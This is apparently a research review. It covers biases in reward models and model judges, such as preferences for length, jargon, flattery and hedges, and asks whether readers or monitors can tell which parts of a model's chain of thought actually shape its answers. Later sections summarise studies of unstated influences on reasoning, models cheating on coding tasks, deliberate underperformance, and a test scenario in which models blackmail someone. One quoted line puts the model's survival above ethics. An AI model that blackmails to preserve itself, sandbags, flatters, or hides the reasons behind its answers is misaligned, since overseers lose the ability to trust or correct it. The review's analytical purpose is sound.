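*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines where graders and people disagree, using pairs of answers meant to differ in one feature: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

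Each feature had 100 pairs. Three people chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority decided. The graders were four reward models, all trained on the same collection of 80,000 preference pairs, and three model judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the version with the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers calculated two rates over $N$ pairs:

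$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\Delta_i > 0), \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\mathbb{I}(\Delta_i > 0) - h_i\big|.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it isn't. Skew is how often the grader prefers the version with the feature. Miscalibration here is how often the grader disagrees with the human majority, not the usual mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

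Suppose one answer to a question about the benefits of exercise mentions "healthy blood pressure", and the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" instead. A reward model gives the plain answer 1.2 and the jargon answer 1.8, while two of three people prefer the plain one. Then $\Delta$ is 0.6, so the pair adds 1 to the count for skew. Since $h$ is 0, it also adds 1 to the count for miscalibration. The pair would add the same amounts if $\Delta$ were 0.01.

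On average, the reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, compared with 33.7 percent for people. They preferred answers with jargon in 47.5 percent, compared with 20.9 percent for people, and vague answers in about 61 percent. They chose the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people did.

Miscalibration was over 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, 40.6 percent for flattery and 12.6 percent for structure. For comparison, two readers who chose independently, one picking jargon 47.5 percent of the time and the other 20.9 percent, would disagree on 49 percent of pairs. The reward models therefore did no better than chance at predicting when people would accept jargon.

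The model judges also often disagreed with people. They chose flattering answers more often than people did, while the reward models chose them less often.

Some of the disagreement between model graders and people arises because people disagree with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured human agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting by coin toss would average 75 percent. The volunteers averaged 71.9 percent for length and 74.1 percent for flattery, though they could also answer "tie", which lowers the figure. For these two features, the majority vote on a single pair is therefore weak evidence of what people prefer, even if their overall preference for shorter answers is fairly clear.

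The pairs also didn't always isolate the feature being tested. In the published example of vagueness, the specific answer is in paragraphs and the vague one is a bulleted list, so a grader biased toward lists would choose the vague answer because of its format. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required technical knowledge.

### From training data to a correction

Bharadwaj and colleagues suspected that the reward models had learned these preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the answers people chose were more likely to contain jargon and lists than the ones they rejected. People disliked jargon in the controlled pairs, but in ordinary answers it often comes with expertise. A reward model trained only on these choices can't distinguish whether people were rewarding the jargon or the expertise.

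The researchers also report that length had a correlation of −0.09 with human preferences and 0.67 with the preferences of a strong reward model. If both figures come from the controlled pairs, a correlation of 0.67 means that the reward model chose the longer answer about 84 percent of the time, far above the four models' average of 60.1 percent. In that case, 0.67 is too high to represent how much a typical reward model in the study relied on length.

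Changing the training data gives better evidence that it matters. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, most or all of them altered this way. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration |
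|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The improvement was statistically significant only for vagueness and jargon. One limit of the method is that the added feature always appears in the worse answer, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature even where people like it. This is probably why the correction didn't help with structure, which the reward models already chose about as often as people did.

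### Longer answers don't always win

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that the preference for long answers varies by judge, though earlier work often described it as a general fault of model judges. Five model judges compared 50 short answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

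| Judge | Preference for longer answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Verbosity bias therefore varies between judges, although the evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak. Its score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. All five judges could tell when extra length was useful. Given a complete answer and a version cut to about 40 percent of its length, they chose the complete one 88 to 100 percent of the time.

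Judges' ability may explain some of the variation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models. Judges that also process images may be more susceptible. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), wordier versions of an answer affected them even more than changes in the order of the answers.

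Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. Four of the five preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content in 73 to 97 percent of 30 pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, did so in 53 percent, close to the average of 57 percent for two human annotators. But the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study liked structure about as much as the reward models did. Soumik's two annotators are too few to settle which result is typical, and people's preference probably depends on what they are reading.

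Soumik also tested prompting methods for improving the judges. The best method on ordinary conversations was to ask the judge for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order, and record a tie if the verdicts differed. Agreement with human choices rose from 58.0 to 69.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5 to 71.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but didn't improve significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. On a harder test in which one answer was always better, the same method lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5 to 53.5 percent, because every tie counted as a mistake. None of the methods reduced verbosity bias in all the judges.

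### Do graders punish hedges or reward them?

The evidence on hedges appears contradictory. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. GPT-4o had added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to some candidates without changing their content. The table shows how often the judges accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

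| Judge | No added phrase | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedges lowered acceptance for every model judge except GPT-4 Turbo, but people hardly reacted to them. Nine people judged 100 answers, with three people assigned to each of the three versions. Their accuracy was 87.3 percent without added phrases and 87.0 percent with hedges.

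Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite pattern in answers to questions about images. In pairs that GPT-4V had rated and that differed in length by at most 15 percent, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After the researchers trained the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B on preferences from model judges, it produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before, though longer answers could explain part of the increase.

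The two studies gave the judges different tasks. In the first, a judge had to match an answer to a reference, and "I'm not sure" makes the match look less definite. In the second, a judge rated descriptions of pictures, where the main risk is mentioning something that isn't there. If the picture has no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a smaller mistake than "there is a dog". The hedges also differed between the studies. In the second, "suggests" and "indicates" account for nearly two-fifths of the extra hedges in the preferred answers, and these words can introduce an inference from the picture as well as express doubt.

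The comparisons also support different conclusions. The 2024 study added hedges to otherwise unchanged answers, so it shows that the hedges altered the verdicts. The figure of 1.48 is only a correlation across answers by 12 models, and the better models may have hedged more.

Liang and colleagues also ran a controlled test with newer judges. They reworded 96 answers about images, adding hedges, an opening phrase and a closing sentence of filler. The average scores rose from 2.38 to 2.58 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 2.19 to 2.35 with Claude Opus 5 and from 2.13 to 2.29 with GPT-5.5, but we can't tell which change raised them. The judges had also flagged more than half of the original answers as containing things that weren't in the image, and hedging a false claim is arguably an improvement. Liang and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the answers.

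Even the same judge can react differently to hedging depending on the task. Llama 3 70B accepted only 3 percentage points fewer correct answers when they were hedged. But when it chose between answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, adding hedges to the stronger model's answers cut that model's share of wins from 58.6 to 22.8 percent. Nobody asked people to make that choice, and they might also prefer an assistant that doesn't hedge everything it writes.

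Two tests from 2026 check whether model judges prefer confident wording, among other faults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) calls this preference assertiveness bias and controls for length. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs confident wrong answers with hedged right ones. A judge that always favoured hedged answers would get a perfect score on these pairs, so the test can't detect the bias towards hedging that Liang and colleagues describe. Researchers would have to vary confidence and correctness independently to separate their effects, and give the same pairs to people to compare their judgments with the models'.

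### When people are the wrong standard

Whether people react to hedges may also depend on what they are asked. The nine people in the 2024 study judged correctness against a reference. In a project by the research company Prolific, people instead talk to two anonymous models about anything they like and say which they prefer. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses about 50,000 such choices among 51 models.

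Prolific reports how much each feature changes the odds that an answer wins, after adjusting for the general strength of the models. An increase of one standard deviation in flattery multiplied the odds by 1.12, which raises an even chance of winning to 53 percent. The same increase in calibration multiplied the odds by 0.91, which lowers an even chance to 48 percent. Length didn't help (0.96), while achieving the user's goal (1.28) and seeming genuinely engaged (1.31) both helped more than flattery. Language models scored these features, so the figures may include the graders' errors.

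Before adjustment for model strength, flattery multiplied the odds by 1.33. A reward model trained on the raw choices could therefore learn to reward flattery more than twice as much as people do when the models are otherwise equal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier evidence that human raters also favour answers that match a user's views.

The preferences of the intended readers are a sensible standard for layout, tone and length, but a poor one for truth, which developers can check against reference answers or expert judgements. Flattery is harder to classify, because users may like it and still be worse off. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the correction made them choose these answers even less. This increased their miscalibration with human preferences, but a developer who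 wants a model to give candid advice might consider it an improvement.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model endorse false beliefs more often than it did before, and it isn't meant to match people's choices. The developer would still need a way to tell which beliefs are false, since a penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming users' correct beliefs.

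## Can people tell which parts of a model's written reasoning matter to it?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text clearly affects the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave models one another's reasoning, accuracy depended almost entirely on the text and hardly at all on which model read it. But someone who reads the text to check a model also needs to know which parts affected the answer, and people seem to be poor at identifying them.

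### Why people read it

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that reasoning text can contain things the final answer leaves out, which helps researchers spot deception. Other researchers use the text to explain how a model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving reasoning text treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

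*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five necessary conditions for this kind of check, including that the model needs the text for complex reasoning and that the text reflects the model's actual computation. The reader also has to be able to follow the text. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people examined the model's initial plan, others looked for key assumptions, and others watched for repetition. Many found the text too long, and its self-corrections made it hard to connect premises to conclusions. In user studies for *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning text as less interpretable than summaries or explanations of it.

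### Deleting one sentence at a time

Ratings show whether people feel they understand a text, but they may be wrong. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences influence later ones. To find out which sentences really did, the researchers deleted one sentence, kept all the others, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. Let $T$ be the question and all the reasoning before the later sentence, and let $T_{-c}$ be the same text without sentence $c$. If $f$ gives the sentence that the model writes next, then $c$ influences the later sentence when

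$$f(T) \not\approx f(T_{-c}).$$

The symbol $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning.

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B each solved 15 school maths problems, always choosing the most likely next token so that no sentence could change by chance. Another model rated how similar the original and rewritten sentences were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

Eighty people then answered the same 50 multiple-choice questions. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and they could earn a bonus for a high score. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which would change the target if deleted. As a hint, people also saw how the rewritten target began.

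People picked the right sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent. People with a scientific background or experience with reasoning text did no better than the rest, and taking longer over a question didn't help. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right on only 40 percent of those questions.

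People averaged 29 percent, but they scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's text and only 20.9 percent on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. They must have had a consistent but wrong idea of which sentences mattered in Qwen3's text. The difference between the models may not hold for their other texts, though, because each model had only about 25 questions and the statistical test didn't account for some questions being harder than others.

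### "Let me break this down"

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his total distance for the week. The target sentence in the model's reasoning is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates are an opening remark that James is doing sprints, a restatement of the problem with all its numbers, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and a remark about understanding the components.

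The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that sentence, the model began, "So first, maybe I should find" instead of listing the facts one by one. Deleting the restatement made no difference, even though it looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres. This is probably because the model could still read the length of a sprint in the problem itself.

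In another text, about buying discounted glasses, the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" Most people thought the model wrote it because of an earlier sentence that worked out the discounted price. The sentence that mattered was "Okay, let's see" at the beginning. When the researchers deleted it, the model skipped the check and went straight to the total.

People would normally treat such remarks as filler. Filler in a user's prompt can change a model's answer, and these examples suggest that filler in a model's own text can change what it writes next. But in a problem about sheep in three cities, the influential sentence was a substantive one that gave the number of sheep in Seattle.

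Deletion is a strict test, but it has weaknesses as a measure of what matters. Deleting a sentence can change a later one without changing the line of reasoning. For example, the model can start a problem about how far James runs each week by listing the facts or by deciding what to find, and the answer is 540 metres either way. The researchers also didn't test whether the deletions changed any final answers.

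Choosing the most likely token can also exaggerate small effects. Suppose a model assigns a 41 percent probability to one way of starting a sentence and 40 percent to another. If deleting "Hmm" makes the second more likely than the first, the whole sentence changes even though the probabilities hardly moved. Counting only clear changes in meaning doesn't solve this, since two nearly equally likely sentences can mean very different things.

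The test can also miss sentences that the model uses. If the same fact appears in two places, deleting either one may have no effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that models often restate an idea after a researcher removes it. It also found that sentences inserted into reasoning text from elsewhere had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model itself produced at that point. A text with a sentence cut out may be similarly unnatural for the model.

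Levy and colleagues show that readers can't reliably trace how one sentence in a model's reasoning led to another. They also conclude that models use language by very different rules from people's, but their results don't establish this because they didn't run the same test on reasoning written by people. Readers might be just as bad at guessing which sentence a student could leave out of a worked solution without changing the next one.

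### Measuring a step by its effect on the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid some of these problems by measuring how much a step changes the model's chance of reaching its final answer. They take the reasoning up to some point, $s$, and have the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that end in the same answer as the original estimates the value $V(s)$. They then add the next step, $a$, and repeat the process to estimate $Q(s,a)$. The step's *advantage* is the difference:

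$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

In one response to a geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check its work. The first time, it wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and its chance of reaching its final, correct answer did not change. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This led it to find a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52 to about 94 percent, an advantage of 0.42. The two steps sound equally important, so a reader would have little reason to expect such different effects.

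A jump of 42 points is much too large to be random variation, but comparing two sets of 50 continuations can't reliably detect differences smaller than about 28 points. To find smaller effects, Du and colleagues pooled the results from neighbouring steps where the chance stayed level. They called a step *consequential* if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 points in either direction. Such steps were rare, making up only 1.8 percent of steps in maths answers by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off.

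The researchers then tested whether other models could find the consequential steps by reading the text. They gave four Qwen models the problem, the correct answer, the full response and one step to judge. On a measure that rewards both finding consequential steps and avoiding false alarms, the best judge scored about 0.065, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. Even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6, because the measurements of advantage are imprecise.

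Training helped mostly on wrong answers. The researchers created what they call critics by training versions of the same four models on measured values from other responses. The table shows how many of the steps that the stronger critics ranked in the top 0.5 percent were consequential.

| | Wrong final answers | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling | about 61% | 72% |

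The critics' success with wrong answers may not reflect much understanding of the reasoning. The small model often produced a wrong answer at the end instead of building up to it, so a critic could do well by flagging the step that states the answer. In right answers, the steps that matter are more often expressions of doubt and self-checks. A critic could learn that such steps matter more often than others, but the two checks in the geometry problem show why this isn't enough to tell which one matters.

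Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text may not contain enough information to identify these steps. But the largest critic had only 32 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 might find clues it missed. Du and colleagues also didn't test people, so the human evidence still comes from Levy and colleagues' 50 questions.

A step with no advantage can still be necessary. If a model must work out part of a logical expression and would always get it right, writing that part down doesn't change its chance of success, even though getting it wrong would make the model fail. The same is probably true of the sprint problem. Both of Levy and colleagues' models solved all 15 problems, so they would probably reach 540 from almost any point in the text, and few steps would have much advantage. So "Let me break this down" can determine the next sentence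 without affecting the answer.

### When the model needs the text

Easy maths is a poor test of reasoning text if the model can answer without reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settled on an answer. They cut the reasoning short at different points and made the model answer at once. They also trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which answer, if any, the unfinished text pointed to.

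On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers often gave the model's final answer from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. The model went on writing as if it were still deciding. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the text was a much better guide to the model's progress toward an answer.

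The researchers summarised this as the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text-reading model's, where 0 means that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The two values were closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its internal state even on the hard science questions.

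*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also found that steps written after a model has settled on an answer have little effect on that answer. These steps need not be deceptive. A student who knows the answer may still write out the working, and developers train models to reason before they answer.

Among DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives, the probe could generally predict the answer earlier in larger models. A stronger model may therefore need its reasoning text for fewer questions, which would make the text less informative on easy tasks. It would still need the text for tasks it can barely do.

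Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check", and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large change in the model's expected answer. But they didn't consistently occur at the same point as the change. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain during the response, but only weak evidence that its expected answer changed at that sentence.

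### Influences that the text leaves out

Even text that a model can't do without may omit something that affected the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patients' records. They removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 responses with and without it. If $p_1$ is the share of correct diagnoses with the detail and $p_0$ the share without it, then at least

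$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct diagnoses depended on it. For example, if the model is right 50 percent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 percent when it doesn't, $R$ is 0.2.

The researchers focused on cases where a detail made a clear difference and where the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1 percent of the time without reasoning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of correct responses, and a note about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24 percent. But the reasoning text almost never used either detail as a reason, so a doctor reading it would probably conclude that the patient's sex played no part.

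To test whether the model took details such as the patient's sex into account only after writing out its reasoning, Bürger and colleagues added each detail just after the model had settled on an answer, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for thyroxine. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, which the details changed without being given as reasons.

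Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in responses where a small DeepSeek model followed a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, without mentioning it. The hint's influence built up over many sentences, and the model wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often than without the hint. To detect this influence, a reader would have to notice that some of the usual doubts were missing.

These results qualify more favourable ones from Emmons and colleagues. As Bürger and colleagues describe that earlier work, checks of reasoning text were close to perfect when the model needed the text. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what the model needs the text for. For example, a model may need to write out a diagnosis without having to spend several sentences on the patient's sex. They expect a check to work when the model must reason at length about the thing the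 reader is looking for, but they haven't tested this directly. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves more generally that a text can be necessary for an answer without helping a reader detect a particular property of it.

Bürger and colleagues' largest model had 31 billion parameters, and a larger one might mention more of its reasons. It might also take more details into account without needing to write about them.

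### Spotting a plan is easier than finding a cause

People who monitor models for misconduct often have a simpler task than Levy and colleagues' participants, because they don't need to know which sentence led to which if the model writes that it is going to cheat. Bürger and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models that read reasoning text reliably caught other models cheating on programming tasks. Results were mixed for detecting models that deliberately did badly on a test, where the reader has to work out why an answer is wrong.

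Macar and colleagues show that a model's stated plans can be better evidence of what drives its behavior than its stated motives. They studied four models, including DeepSeek-R1, in a test scenario where the model could blackmail someone. They took responses that ended in blackmail, removed a sentence, and had the model continue, repeating this until the sentence's idea no longer came back. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were easy to remove, and blackmail remained about as likely without them. Sentences about how to carry out the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect on how likely blackmail was.

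Someone who read these texts would be right to raise the alarm but could be wrong about why the model resorted to blackmail. A developer who believed the stated motive might try to make the model care less about its own survival, which might not prevent the blackmail. The study doesn't show how often a model would blackmail someone without writing down a plan, because the researchers started only from responses that ended in blackmail.

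### What a reader may conclude

Readers can safely check the argument in a model's reasoning text. If a model writes that 20 percent of 20 is 5, the calculation is wrong whether or not the model relied on it. A stated plan to deceive or cheat is also a good reason to investigate. The text is usually a better guide to the model's progress on a task it can't do without reasoning than on an easy question.

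Readers should be much more careful about explaining why a model gave an answer. A step that looks important may have had no effect, and a stated reason may not be the one that mattered. Leaving a detail out of the stated reasons is especially weak evidence that it didn't matter, since the thyroid diagnoses depended on details that the text hardly ever gave as reasons.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a text shouldn't be called *unfaithful*, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, just because it leaves out a hint. Any short account of a large computation has to omit something, and in some models, over half of the texts flagged this way were faithful according to other tests. This is a fair defence of the text as a partial account, but the omitted part may be what a reader needs, as when a patient wants to know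 whether her sex affected a diagnosis.

She would learn more if someone ran the model many times with and without mention of her sex. That comparison would show only how often her sex affects the diagnosis. As Bürger and colleagues point out, it can't establish whether her sex affected the diagnosis in the one response she received.
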